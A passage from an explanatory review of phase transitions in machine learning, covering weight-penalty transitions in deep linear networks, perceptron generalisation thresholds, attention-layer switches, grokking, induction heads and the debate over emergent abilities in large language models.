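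Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly changes the weights by a small step that reduces the loss. At γ = 0.1, a chain that starts at w = 0.05 returns to zero and learns nothing, while one that starts at w = 0.2 reaches an output of 0.90. Training the chain at γ = 0.5 and then slowly weakening the penalty, without adding noise, leaves the output at zero all the way down to γ = 0. When the penalty is strengthened instead, a chain that has already learned keeps its ability until γ reaches about 0.47. This is the hysteresis of a first-order transition, which the two-weight chain does not have.

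Ziyin and Ueda found the same sensitivity when they trained networks with two hidden layers (layers between the input and output). Networks whose initial weights had a typical size of 0.3 tended to learn, while those that started at 0.01 tended to get stuck at zero.

Changing the three-weight chain's penalty from 3γw² to 3γw⁴ removes the jump. The best w then satisfies w³ + 2γw = 1, which has exactly one positive solution for every γ, and that solution changes smoothly with γ. Ziyin and Ueda recommend this kind of penalty. In their experiments, it eliminated the state in which the best network outputs nothing, but training still took a long time to move away from zero.

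### From chains to networks

Ziyin and Ueda's theorems cover linear networks of any width, in which each neuron outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, possibly with random noise. Ziyin and Ueda use Ehrenfest's definition of the order of a transition, with the lowest achievable loss as the free energy.

| Hidden layers | Transition as the penalty changes |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| One | Second-order |
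| Two or more | First-order |
| Infinitely many | The loss itself jumps, at γ = 0 |

A chain of n weights has n − 1 hidden layers, so it fits this table. With one hidden layer, the transition occurs when γ equals the strength of the correlation between the inputs and the correct outputs, regardless of the number of weights.

Real networks are not linear, but Ziyin and Ueda saw the same pattern when they trained networks with tanh neurons, whose response is S-shaped. They warn that the theory may not apply to ReLU neurons, a very common type that outputs zero when its summed input is negative, because their response has a corner at zero.

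Data usually contain more than one feature to learn. Ladewig and colleagues extend the theory to networks with several outputs and find a separate transition for each independent feature, in order from strongest to weakest. The table shows their formula applied to three features with strengths of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.30.

| Strength of the feature | One hidden layer: γ at which it appears | Two hidden layers: γ at which it appears | Two hidden layers: size of the jump |
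|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.37 | 0.475 |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.275 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

Each feature grows from zero without a jump in a network with one hidden layer, but jumps to half its full strength in a network with two, so the second network's overall performance improves in three separate jumps. The exact formula applies only when the features of the inputs line up with those of the outputs.

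### Learning a rule from examples

Developers are more likely to ask what happens as they add data. The earliest answer comes from work on the perceptron, a single artificial neuron that multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs "yes" if the sum is positive and "no" otherwise. In the teacher–student set-up, a "teacher" perceptron with hidden weights labels random inputs, and a "student" perceptron is trained on these examples to reproduce the teacher's rule. The control parameter is the number of examples per weight. The generalisation error is the share of new inputs for which the student's output differs from the teacher's.

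If every weight is either +1 or −1, the lowest possible error jumps to zero at about 1.25 examples per weight. Géza Györgyi predicted this in 1990 using methods from statistical physics that mathematicians did not consider rigorous. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung, 1990) also reported a discontinuous transition, with a metastable state alongside perfect generalisation. Baum and Lyuu's *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* soon proved that, with 2.08 examples per weight, the teacher's weights are almost certainly the only ones that fit all the examples. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) made the theory rigorous and confirmed Györgyi's threshold, at about 1.249. In the same paper, the error fell smoothly when the weights could vary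 continuously.

Kinzel presents a simplified calculation that shows where the jump comes from. It assumes very noisy training, in which case the free energy per weight is

f = aε − s.

Here a is the number of examples per weight divided by the strength of the noise, ε is the generalisation error, and s is the entropy, which measures how many students have that error. The error is θ/π, where θ is the angle between the student's weights and the teacher's. If the weights are ±1 and a fraction δ of the student's weights are wrong, then cos θ = 1 − 2δ and s = −δ ln δ − (1 − δ) ln(1 − δ). If the weights can take any value, then s = ln(sin θ). Minimising f gives the following errors.

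| a | Error with ±1 weights | Error with continuous weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| 1.69 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 1.71 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 |

With ±1 weights, the error drops from 0.30 to 0 at a ≈ 1.70. Just before the jump, about 21 percent of the student's weights are wrong.

The student skips the intermediate values because there are comparatively few nearly correct students, and the examples soon rule them out. A student with only 1 percent of its weights wrong still misclassifies about 6 percent of inputs. Students with many wrong weights make more mistakes but are vastly more numerous. The two minima are therefore the large group of mediocre students and the teacher itself. With continuous weights, a student can get arbitrarily close to the teacher, and its error shrinks gradually.

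Models with continuous weights can also jump. *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines* (Schwarze and Hertz, 1993) studies committee machines, in which many perceptrons vote on the answer. It finds first-order transitions with both binary and continuous weights.

### Enough data, but no known way to use it

The figure of 1.249 is for the best student that the data allow, but finding that student by exhaustive search is impractical, since even 100 binary weights would take about 10³⁰ checks. The efficient method that Barbier and colleagues analyse, generalised approximate message passing, starts with an uninformed estimate of each weight and repeatedly refines it. It reaches zero error only above about 1.493 examples per weight, so its jump requires almost 20 percent more examples than the best student's.

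Between the two thresholds, the mediocre state is metastable, like supercooled water, and the method gets stuck in it. At 1.493, that state stops being a local optimum.

Barbier and colleagues suspect that no efficient algorithm can do better in this gap, but nobody had proved it when they wrote. The more recent *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) is consistent with a gap. It lists four algorithms that solve the binary perceptron when the number of examples per weight is outside a window from about 1.0 to 1.5. In the lower part of the window, a huge number of students fit the examples, but finding even one is hard.

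A small change to the rule makes both the jump and the gap larger. In this version, the teacher's answer depends only on the size of the weighted sum, not its sign, and is yes for the half of inputs with the largest sums. Barbier and colleagues calculated that the best possible student then jumps from chance accuracy to perfect accuracy at 1 example per weight. The jump could not happen earlier, because each yes-or-no answer supplies at most one bit of information and each weight contains one bit. But message passing does no better than guessing until about 1.36 examples per weight, and it finds the exact rule only above 1.566. They also trained an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers on this task, and it learned the rule only approximately, even with considerably more data.

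The later threshold is usually the relevant one for a forecaster. It can move without new data if someone invents a better algorithm.

### Attention that switches from position to meaning

Modern language models are built from attention layers, which set how much each token (a word or part of a word) draws on every other token. This amount can depend on the tokens' positions in the text or on their meanings.

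In *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024) calculated whether a single attention layer, the student, should learn to rely on position or content. Each "sentence" consists of two random vectors, which a teacher combines partly by position and partly by content. The training loss has one minimum at which the student relies partly on position and another at which it relies on content. With few examples per dimension of the vectors, the positional minimum is lower. Above a critical number of examples per dimension, the semantic minimum is lower, and the lowest-loss student's overlap with the teacher's semantic weights jumps from zero to a positive value. This is a first-order transition by the definition in the first section.

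Cui and colleagues compared the attention layer with a linear model that can use only positions. The linear model was more accurate while the attention layer relied on position. The attention layer became more accurate only after the switch, and in some cases this took noticeably more data than the switch required.

The jump might not appear in ordinary training. To confirm their calculation, Cui and colleagues started gradient descent close to the minimum they wanted to test, which for the semantic minimum meant starting at the teacher's weights. From random starting points, training could end in either minimum or get stuck elsewhere.

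Later work on attention shows that this difficulty does not arise in every model. Troiani, Cui and colleagues analysed two attention layers in a row in *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (2025) and found that each becomes learnable at a different amount of data. They calculated the best possible error and the error of message passing separately, since the two can differ. *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models* (2025) covers models with much larger attention matrices and finds that message passing achieves the best possible performance in the setting studied.

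### One task, two types of transition

*Phase Transitions in Attention* shows most clearly that a design choice can determine the type of transition. In it, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained a single attention layer to copy the previous token at each position in a sequence. Language models need this skill to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

They compared two versions of the layer. Standard attention uses a function called softmax to turn its scores into positive shares that add up to 1, while linear attention uses the scores directly.

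| Training sequences | Softmax attention | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Attends equally to all tokens | Contributes nothing |
| 100 | Still attends equally to all tokens | Attends equally to all tokens |
| About 300 | Jumps to copying | Begins to show the copying pattern |
| 800 | Copies | Copies, after a gradual change |

Softmax attention has a first-order transition at about 300 sequences. Linear attention has a continuous transition between 20 and 100 sequences, when it starts to use the other tokens, and then a crossover as copying gradually takes over. Both end up with the same skill. Results from training with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent, agreed well with the theory. A first-order transition does not always leave training stuck, since all the softmax runs reached the best solution, while Lavie and colleagues had to pick out the linear runs that did.

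Lavie and colleagues' formula predicts where the jump in softmax attention will come for different sequence lengths and vocabulary sizes, and their experiments confirm it. By the formula's leading term, doubling the sequence length from 25 to 50 roughly triples the data needed. Someone who had seen the jump in short sequences could therefore have forecast it for longer ones. For this reason, the paper's conclusion that the jump is "intrinsically unpredictable from observable quantities" seems too strong. The paper reasons that nothing measurable changes beforehand, but that only rules out forecasting the jump from a single layer's training results.

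Transitions in softmax attention can also be continuous. An attention layer usually has several heads, each of which distributes attention in its own way. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses softmax heads that must find the one informative token in a sequence. Part of that token's signal is always the same, and part flips sign at random from one sequence to the next. With little data, two heads learn the same pattern and use only the constant part. Above a critical number of examples per dimension, they diverge and each specialises in one sign. This transition is continuous, and training from random starting points found the predicted solutions. When the penalty on large weights is weak, there is also an intermediate phase in which the heads differ only because they have fitted different noise in the data, which does not help them find the signal.

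Catteau and colleagues also trained a small version of BERT, a language model, on datasets of different sizes. Attention heads that track grammatical relations appeared over a fairly narrow range of dataset sizes. The researchers say this "strongly" suggests a phase transition, but acknowledge that finite experiments cannot establish one. If BERT behaves like their solvable model, its heads specialise without a jump. The researchers propose repeating the experiment with models of several sizes, which would help locate the right control parameter and could show whether the change keeps getting sharper as the models grow.

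### Assumptions behind the calculations

Most of these results hold in the thermodynamic limit, in which the numbers of examples and weights go to infinity at a fixed ratio. Ziyin and Ueda, however, find exact transitions even in a chain of two or three weights, because they assume that training selects the lowest point of the loss. With random fluctuations, a small network would move between the minima, and its average output would change smoothly.

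Each calculation describes the best solution, an equilibrium, or the result of one particular algorithm, and whether ordinary training reaches the same result has to be checked for each model. Ziyin and Ueda provide proofs, as do Barbier and colleagues, while Cui and colleagues and Catteau and colleagues rely partly on unproven assumptions, which their simulations support.

The assumption of a single, well-defined control parameter is the hardest to apply to real AI systems. In the perceptron, this parameter is the ratio of examples to weights. If teacher and student both double in size and the student receives twice as many examples, the ratio stays the same and the student remains on the same side of the transition. Developers of language models also tend to increase data and model size together, but the language to be learned does not grow with the model. Nobody knows which ratio, if any,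 would be the control parameter for language models, or whether a given scaling recipe would ever move a model past a critical value.

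## Sudden-looking changes during a training run

Many of the graphs that people call phase transitions have training time on the horizontal axis. They show, for example, a network's loss staying flat for thousands of steps and then dropping within a few hundred. But training time is not a control parameter like the temperature of a magnet or the number of examples given to a perceptron, which an experimenter can hold fixed while the system settles. A network can't settle while held at step 10,000, because it settles by taking more steps. A training curve records the approach to equilibrium, which can include a long plateau and then a sudden change even if the equilibrium stays the same.

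### A plateau and a steep rise from two weights

A network with only two weights already behaves this way. It multiplies its input by w₁ and the result by w₂. The input is 1 and the correct output is also 1, so the output is u = w₁w₂ and the loss is (1 − u)²/2. Gradient descent with very small steps moves each weight down the slope of the loss:

dw₁/dt = (1 − u) w₂ and dw₂/dt = (1 − u) w₁.

Time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. If the two weights start equal, they stay equal, and the output obeys

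du/dt = 2u(1 − u).

The factor u makes learning slow at first, because the gradient on each weight is proportional to the other weight and both are tiny. The factor 1 − u makes learning slow again at the end. Starting from u = 0.001, the solution is u = 1/(1 + 999e^(−2t)).

| Time | Output | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
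| 5 | 0.96 | 0.001 |

The output reaches 10 percent at t = 2.35, 50 percent at 3.45 and 90 percent at 4.55, so the main rise takes about 2.2 units of time. This is the S-curve from the first section, which is analytic everywhere, so the rise is not a phase transition of any order. The best output is 1 throughout the run, and the loss falls all the way along the path to it.

Smaller starting weights delay the rise in output but don't make it take longer. From u = 10⁻¹², the output takes 12.7 units to reach 10 percent, then the same 2.2 units as before to go from 10 to 90 percent. On a graph of the whole run, this rise looks much more abrupt than the one in the table, although the network and the task are the same.

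A chain of three weights that starts from the same output of 0.001 stays low for longer, about 8 units of time, and then rises from 10 to 90 percent in about 2. As the penalty on large weights varies, the two-weight chain has a continuous transition and the three-weight chain has a first-order one. Both chains have an S-shaped training curve even without the penalty, so we can't infer from an S shape which type of transition a network has, or whether it has one.

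### Induction heads

The best-known case in language models is the formation of induction heads, which Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described in 2022. An induction head is an attention head that continues patterns from earlier in a text. If "Ada Lovelace" has already appeared and the model reads "Ada" again, the head makes "Lovelace" a more likely next word.

According to *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. All those with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The researchers measured in-context learning, or how much better a model predicts tokens late in a text than tokens near the beginning. This advantage was below 0.15 nats before the change and about 0.4 nats afterwards at every model size.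 A nat is a unit of log-probability, so an advantage of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as near the beginning, compared with less than 1.2 times before the change.

The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is as long as all the training before it. In a run of 10 trillion tokens, a window of the same size would take up 0.025 percent of the graph's width and look like a vertical line. The change therefore looks more abrupt the longer the developers keep training afterwards.

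An induction head needs two attention heads in different layers. One looks back from each token to the token before it, and the other uses this information to find what followed the current token last time. One-layer models cannot combine heads this way, which is consistent with the change not appearing in them. The first kind of head develops before the second. Neither helps much with continuing patterns without the other, just as neither weight in the two-weight network can produce an output alone. This dependence could be enough to produce a plateau and then a steep rise.

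A sudden-looking change may still involve a real transition. Lavie and colleagues found one in softmax attention for a related skill, copying the previous token. But they found it by varying the number of training sequences, a control parameter that they could fix before training the network to the end. A curve from a single run cannot provide the same evidence.

### Grokking

Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported grokking in 2022. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo a prime number, where only the remainder after division by that prime counts. They showed each network some of the possible equations and tested it on the rest. It soon answered all its training equations correctly but did little better than guessing on the others. Much later, it learned to answer those too.

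In the best-known example, the network mastered the training equations within 1,000 steps, made little progress on the other equations before step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to master them. The improvement looks like a leap on the usual graph because its time axis is logarithmic, which squeezes everything after step 100,000 into the last sixth. On a linear axis, the improvement takes up nine-tenths of the run. In some other experiments, the improvement is short compared with the delay before it, even on a linear axis.

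The length of the wait varies greatly, even between networks that differ only in their random seeds. Opus and Lu (2026), in *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition*, trained 16 such networks on 40 percent of the equations for addition modulo 113. The networks took between 4,372 and 26,838 epochs (passes through the training data) to reach 99 percent accuracy and hold it for 1,000 epochs. Accuracy averaged over these runs would rise far more gradually than accuracy in any one of them. With 30 percent of the equations, 11 of 16 networks met this standard within 40,000 epochs, and with 25 percent none did.

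Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, also affects the wait before grokking. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) describes training with a small penalty as a two-stage process. The network first finds weights that fit the training data. The penalty then slowly moves it towards smaller weights that fit equally well, over a time inversely proportional to the penalty's strength. In this account, grokking needs neither a barrier nor a second minimum. Opus and Lu cite Kataria's experimental study of 384 configurations, in which making the penalty ten times stronger shortened the wait about fourfold.

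### Is grokking first-order, continuous or glassy?

Several research groups have nevertheless classified grokking as a phase transition in the physics sense. They disagree about which kind it is, partly because they vary different quantities.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, study networks at equilibrium. They train with added random noise until the network settles, and then vary the number of examples, the noise or the width of the network. One of their models uses a teacher function with a linear part and a harder cubic part. The order parameter is the overlap between a hidden neuron's weights and the teacher's.

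With little data or much noise, every neuron's overlap fluctuates around zero. At a critical point, a second minimum at an overlap of about 1 becomes as low as the one at zero, and some neurons jump the wide gap between them. Only a few neurons jump at first, so the amount of the cubic part that the network has learned grows gradually from zero. Rubin and colleagues compare this to water vapour in a shrinking container, where droplets form and take up a growing share of the water.

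In their calculation for modular addition, the transition is first-order in the neurons' weights, but the test error does not jump. It stays constant as the noise falls to 0.227, then decreases continuously by about 30 percent as the noise falls to 0.175, while the two kinds of neuron coexist. A graph of the error has only a corner where the improvement begins.

The calculation is also only indirectly connected to delayed learning. It uses an approximation that removes the difference between training examples and new ones, though Rubin and colleagues report that the same changes inside the network occur with finite datasets. They relate the amount of data to training time by observing that networks often behave similarly whichever of the two is varied. This is a reasonable guess, but they don't derive it.

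Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, do use training time as the varied quantity, and find a second-order transition. In their simplest model, positive examples lie above ε on a line and negative ones lie below −ε, with a gap between them. The network has one adjustable number, a threshold b, and calls everything above b positive. If b starts above ε, the network misclassifies the positive examples between ε and b. With an exponential distribution of examples, the test error is

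E = (1 − e^(ε − b))/2 while b is above ε, and 0 after that.

Take ε = 0.1, and suppose that training moves the threshold from 1 towards 0 as b = e^(−t). The error falls from 0.30 at the start to 0.12 at t = 1 and 0.02 at t = 2, and reaches zero at t = 2.30. The curve has a corner there, because its slope jumps from −0.05 to zero. Žunkovič and Ilievski call this non-analytic point a transition. But the error falls about four times as fast at the start of training as it does just before the corner. The corner exists because there are no examples inside the gap, and the threshold itself passes ε without any sudden change.

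Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* that grokking is not a first-order transition. When a liquid cools too fast to crystallise, its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement called a glass, which then changes extremely slowly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a network that memorises its training data is in a similar state. They treat the training loss as the energy and define the entropy as the logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a given training loss and test accuracy. They mapped this entropy for a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 67.

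At a fixed low training loss, the measured entropy rises all the way from memorising states to generalising ones, which is good evidence against a barrier between them. Free energy is energy minus temperature times entropy, so with the loss fixed it falls along that path at every temperature, and the memorising state cannot be metastable. The main weakness is that the map has only two coordinates and could miss a barrier in some other direction.

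Zhang and colleagues also argue that the test accuracy with the highest entropy varies continuously with the training loss, whereas a first-order transition would need a gap. This argument is less convincing, because we would expect a continuous curve from either type of transition when energy is on the horizontal axis. Boiling, for example, is first-order, but the volume of water in a kettle changes continuously when plotted against the heat supplied.

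They also built an optimiser called WanD, which adds random motion and steers towards unexplored values of the training loss. On modular addition, WanD and the standard optimiser, AdamW, both generalised after about 2,000 steps, but WanD did so without a long delay between learning the training equations and learning the others. The delay therefore depends at least partly on the training method. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) takes the same view, describing a network that stays among poor solutions for a long time even though better ones are accessible and far more numerous.

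If training did have to cross a barrier, the waiting time should grow exponentially with the barrier's height, as it does for supercooled water. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested a related idea on 500 small networks, of which 168 grokked. The logarithm of the waiting time varied with the free-energy difference between the memorising and generalising states in the predicted direction, but only weakly. Even a strong result would have left open whether training crosses a barrier, because the difference between two minima is not the height of the barrier between them. At a first-order transition, for example, a barrier separates two minima of equal free energy. Lakkapragada lists a way of measuring the barrier as future work.

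*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to identify a transition. The control parameter is the fraction of equations used for training, and the system size is the prime p in addition modulo p. The order parameter compares how much of the variation in the network's internal activity lies in its five strongest directions with how much lies in all the others. Bi, Zhang and colleagues trained 50 networks at each combination of p and training fraction, and averaged the order parameter over the end of each run.

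The change near a training fraction of 0.4 became steeper as p grew. The variation between networks peaked there, and the height of the peak fitted a power of p better than a formula that levels off. Lattice physicists use this comparison to tell a transition from a crossover, and here it favours a transition.

The type of transition remains unclear. A statistic based on the spread of results suggested a continuous transition in the first set of experiments, but looked more like a first-order one at the two largest primes. A first-order transition should split the results for individual networks into two groups, but this did not happen at those primes. The primes ranged only from 53 to 397, less than a factor of eight, and researchers misjudged the type of transition in explosive percolation even with a much wider range. Every run ended by step 40,000, so some of the steepness may reflect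 which networks had enough time to finish.

| Account | Quantity varied | Type of change |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues | Number of examples, noise or width | First-order in the neurons' weights |
| Žunkovič and Ilievski | Training time | Continuous, with a corner in the test error |
| Zhang and colleagues | Training loss | Slow relaxation without a barrier |
| Bi and colleagues | Fraction of equations used for training | A transition of unknown order |

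These accounts conflict less than their labels suggest. The same network could have a transition as the amount of data changes, and still move slowly and smoothly to the better solution when trained on enough data. Zhang and colleagues say their results overturn Rubin and colleagues' conclusion, but add that the difference probably comes from the networks and data used.

Other proposals rely on looser analogies. Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, looks for critical behaviour in the gradients during training. One of the tasks has only four input patterns, all used for both training and evaluation, so it cannot show delayed generalisation. *Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) compares grokking to a liquid freezing, but cautions that quantities such as entropy have no unambiguous definition for a neural network. Opus and Lu tried to test for a transition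 by comparing the weights of independently trained networks. Their program for matching neurons changed what the networks computed, so they recorded the outcome as undetermined.

### Two kinds of transition in one small network

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) treats the amount of data and the training time separately. The toy model, introduced by Anthropic researchers, is a small network that must compress several features into a narrow hidden layer and then reconstruct them. The paper mostly uses six features and two hidden dimensions, so the network represents each feature as an arrow in a plane. In good solutions, the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five features and neglects the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six.

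A Bayesian learner does not pick a single set of weights. It starts with a prior, which gives every possible set a probability, and updates the probabilities as it sees data. The result is the posterior. For n examples, the free energy of a region of weights is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n + c,

where L is the loss of the best solution in the region and c is roughly constant. The learning coefficient λ measures complexity. It is low if many nearby settings of the weights do almost equally well. The region with the lowest free energy has the highest probability.

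| Solution | Loss L | Learning coefficient λ |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.069 | 7 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 |

With few examples, the pentagon's lower complexity can outweigh its higher loss, but n grows faster than ln n, so the hexagon's lower loss must eventually matter more. The formula predicts the switch at about 600 examples, and Chen and colleagues found it between 600 and 700 when they drew samples from the posterior.

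This has the form of a first-order transition, with one solution replacing a separate one as the most probable when the control parameter, here the number of examples, increases. The most probable shape changes from five corners to six, and its loss falls by 30 percent. The probabilities change smoothly, however, since a free-energy difference of 2.2 corresponds to odds of nine to one, so both shapes are common near the critical number of examples.

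Chen and colleagues define a dynamical transition as a change during training in which the weights stay near one critical point of the loss, where its slope is zero, and later arrive near another. On a graph, the loss has a plateau, a drop and a second plateau. The two-weight network also undergoes a dynamical transition by this definition, because it leaves the critical point at zero and arrives at the correct output.

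Either kind can occur without the other. Chen and colleagues trained networks on 1,000 examples, more than enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon. The networks moved through several versions of a square and then to a pentagon, but the researchers never saw one go from a pentagon to a hexagon. Networks may stay at the pentagon because the better solution is too far away or behind a high barrier, much as water can remain liquid below 0 °C.

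Chen and colleagues conjecture that the reverse is rarer, and that each dynamical transition in training has a Bayesian one between the same two states. Their analysis supports this for most of the transitions they observed and is inconclusive for two. Even if the conjecture is right, the Bayesian transition doesn't have to be a jump. In the two-weight network, a prior that favours small weights acts like a penalty whose relative strength falls as data is added, so the most probable output stays at zero up to a critical amount of data and then grows continuously.

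A researcher who reports a phase transition during training may mean that the loss curve is S-shaped, that the weights moved from one critical point to another, or that the posterior switched between solutions. The loss curve alone can support the first claim. The second requires knowing where the critical points are, and the third requires comparing free energies at different amounts of data. If the researcher doesn't specify which claim they are making, the paper is hard to assess, and readers may take evidence for the weakest claim as evidence for the strongest.

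### A small transformer trained on Shakespeare

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Noah Hong and Tao Hong trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. They generated text at intervals during training and counted a word as correct if it appears in the original text. Around epochs 230 to 250, several measures changed together. The average length of correct words began to climb from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed.

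The paper defines first-order and continuous transitions in the standard way, but its results do not establish either. Word length follows an S-curve, like the output of the two-weight network, and the vocabulary of correct words grows fastest over about 150 of the 600 epochs. The paper's control variable is the training epoch, which is not a control parameter in the physicists' sense. The researchers also used only one size of network, so they could not check whether the change sharpens in larger systems.

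Hong and Hong put most weight on the agreement between different statistics, but these are less independent than they appear. One is the dispersion, the variance of a count divided by its mean. They counted the correct words in each block of 21 words. A dispersion of 1 is typical of rare random events, and they interpret a lower value as a sign of structure. But suppose each word is correct with probability q, independently of the others. The dispersion is then 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. At 5 percent correct, these are 0.95 and 0.05, and at 90 percent they are 0.10 and 0.90. The "dispersion flip" that they present as the signature of the transition would therefore occur in any model that gradually got more words right. Gradual improvement would not explain the brief disturbance around epochs 230 to 250, which does suggest that the model was changing how it builds words.

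Hong and Hong also argue that the temporary surge in incorrect words is "diagnostic of first-order phase transitions", because a system must get worse before it can cross a barrier. However, the training loss, the closest equivalent of the free energy here, showed no disturbance. A simpler explanation is that longer words offer more ways to be wrong. With 65 characters, there are 65 possible one-character strings and 4,225 two-character strings. In their section on future work, Hong and Hong themselves leave open whether the transition is first-order or continuous, and propose studying models of different sizes to find out.

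## Abilities that appear as models get larger

Unlike training time, a model's size can serve as a control parameter, because developers fix it before training starts. A graph of an ability against size could therefore show a jump, a continuous transition or a crossover. Telling these apart requires many models with sizes close to the point of change, and the early series of models had very few.

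### Three points on a graph

In 2022, Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples of emergent abilities from several families of language models. On a test of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero as training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then clearly higher at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA showed the same pattern, with the rise at 68 billion. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

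Size alone doesn't determine whether a model has an ability. The 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM did better than chance on 14 tasks, but the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. Wei and colleagues suggest this is because PaLM had better training data and a better design.

The most quoted example is three-digit addition. According to *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of sums right, the 13-billion model 8 percent, and the 175-billion model 80 percent. The last two sizes differ by a factor of 13, with no model between them. At least three curves fit these figures:

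- a jump, where the score stays at 8 percent from 13 billion parameters on and leaps to 80 percent at 60 billion;
- a continuous transition, where the score is zero up to 9.7 billion and then rises by 64 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size;
- a crossover, where the score is e^(−27.7/N^0.933), with N in billions of parameters.

| Parameters | Jump | Continuous transition | Crossover |
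|---|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | under 1% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 30 billion | 8% | 31% | 31% |
| 50 billion | 8% | 45% | 49% |
| 100 billion | 80% | 65% | 69% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The jump could just as well be anywhere else between 13 and 175 billion parameters. A model with 50 billion parameters would have ruled out this particular jump, but it would barely have helped to tell the other two curves apart, because they differ mainly near 9.7 billion, where one has a corner and the other is smooth.

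### How scoring makes a curve steeper

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵.

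| Accuracy per token | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8% | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

As models get larger, the number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the score for whole answers stays low at first and then climbs. The crossover curve for addition has the form that Schaeffer and colleagues derive by assuming that the loss per token falls as a power of model size. They concede that real errors are not independent, but find that treating them as independent reproduces the shape of the published graphs.

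Multiple-choice scoring can even create a true discontinuity. A question scores 1 if the model gives the right option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a hidden score that rises smoothly with scale then produces a step from 0 to 1 where it crosses the threshold. But each step affects only one question, so the total on a test of 1,000 questions with different thresholds would rise in steps of a tenth of a percentage point.

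To test their explanation, Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models of four sizes two kinds of problem: multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, so a small test can make a weak ability look absent.

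Schaeffer and colleagues then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests from many contributors. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. For LaMDA, the sharp changes disappeared when they switched from multiple-choice scoring to the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. They also made image-processing networks seem to gain abilities suddenly, just by scoring them with a sharp threshold.

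These results explain why many curves are steep, but they don't show that the underlying ability improves without a jump. Changing from one of these scores to another alters the steepness of the curve but cannot create or remove a jump. If p, the chance of getting each token right, jumps from 0.5 to 0.9 at some size, then p⁵, the chance of getting all five right, jumps from 0.03 to 0.59, and the average number of wrong tokens jumps from 2.5 to 0.5. Four models are also too few to rule out a jump, because the two largest had 6.7 and 175 billion parameters and almost any curve could pass between them.

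### Objections to the scoring argument

In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) doubt that counting wrong tokens measures arithmetic ability. In their example, the correct answer to 4237 + 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 may have only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. They also point out that some of the apparent smoothness comes from a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10 to 100 percent takes up the same space as one from 1 to 10 percent.

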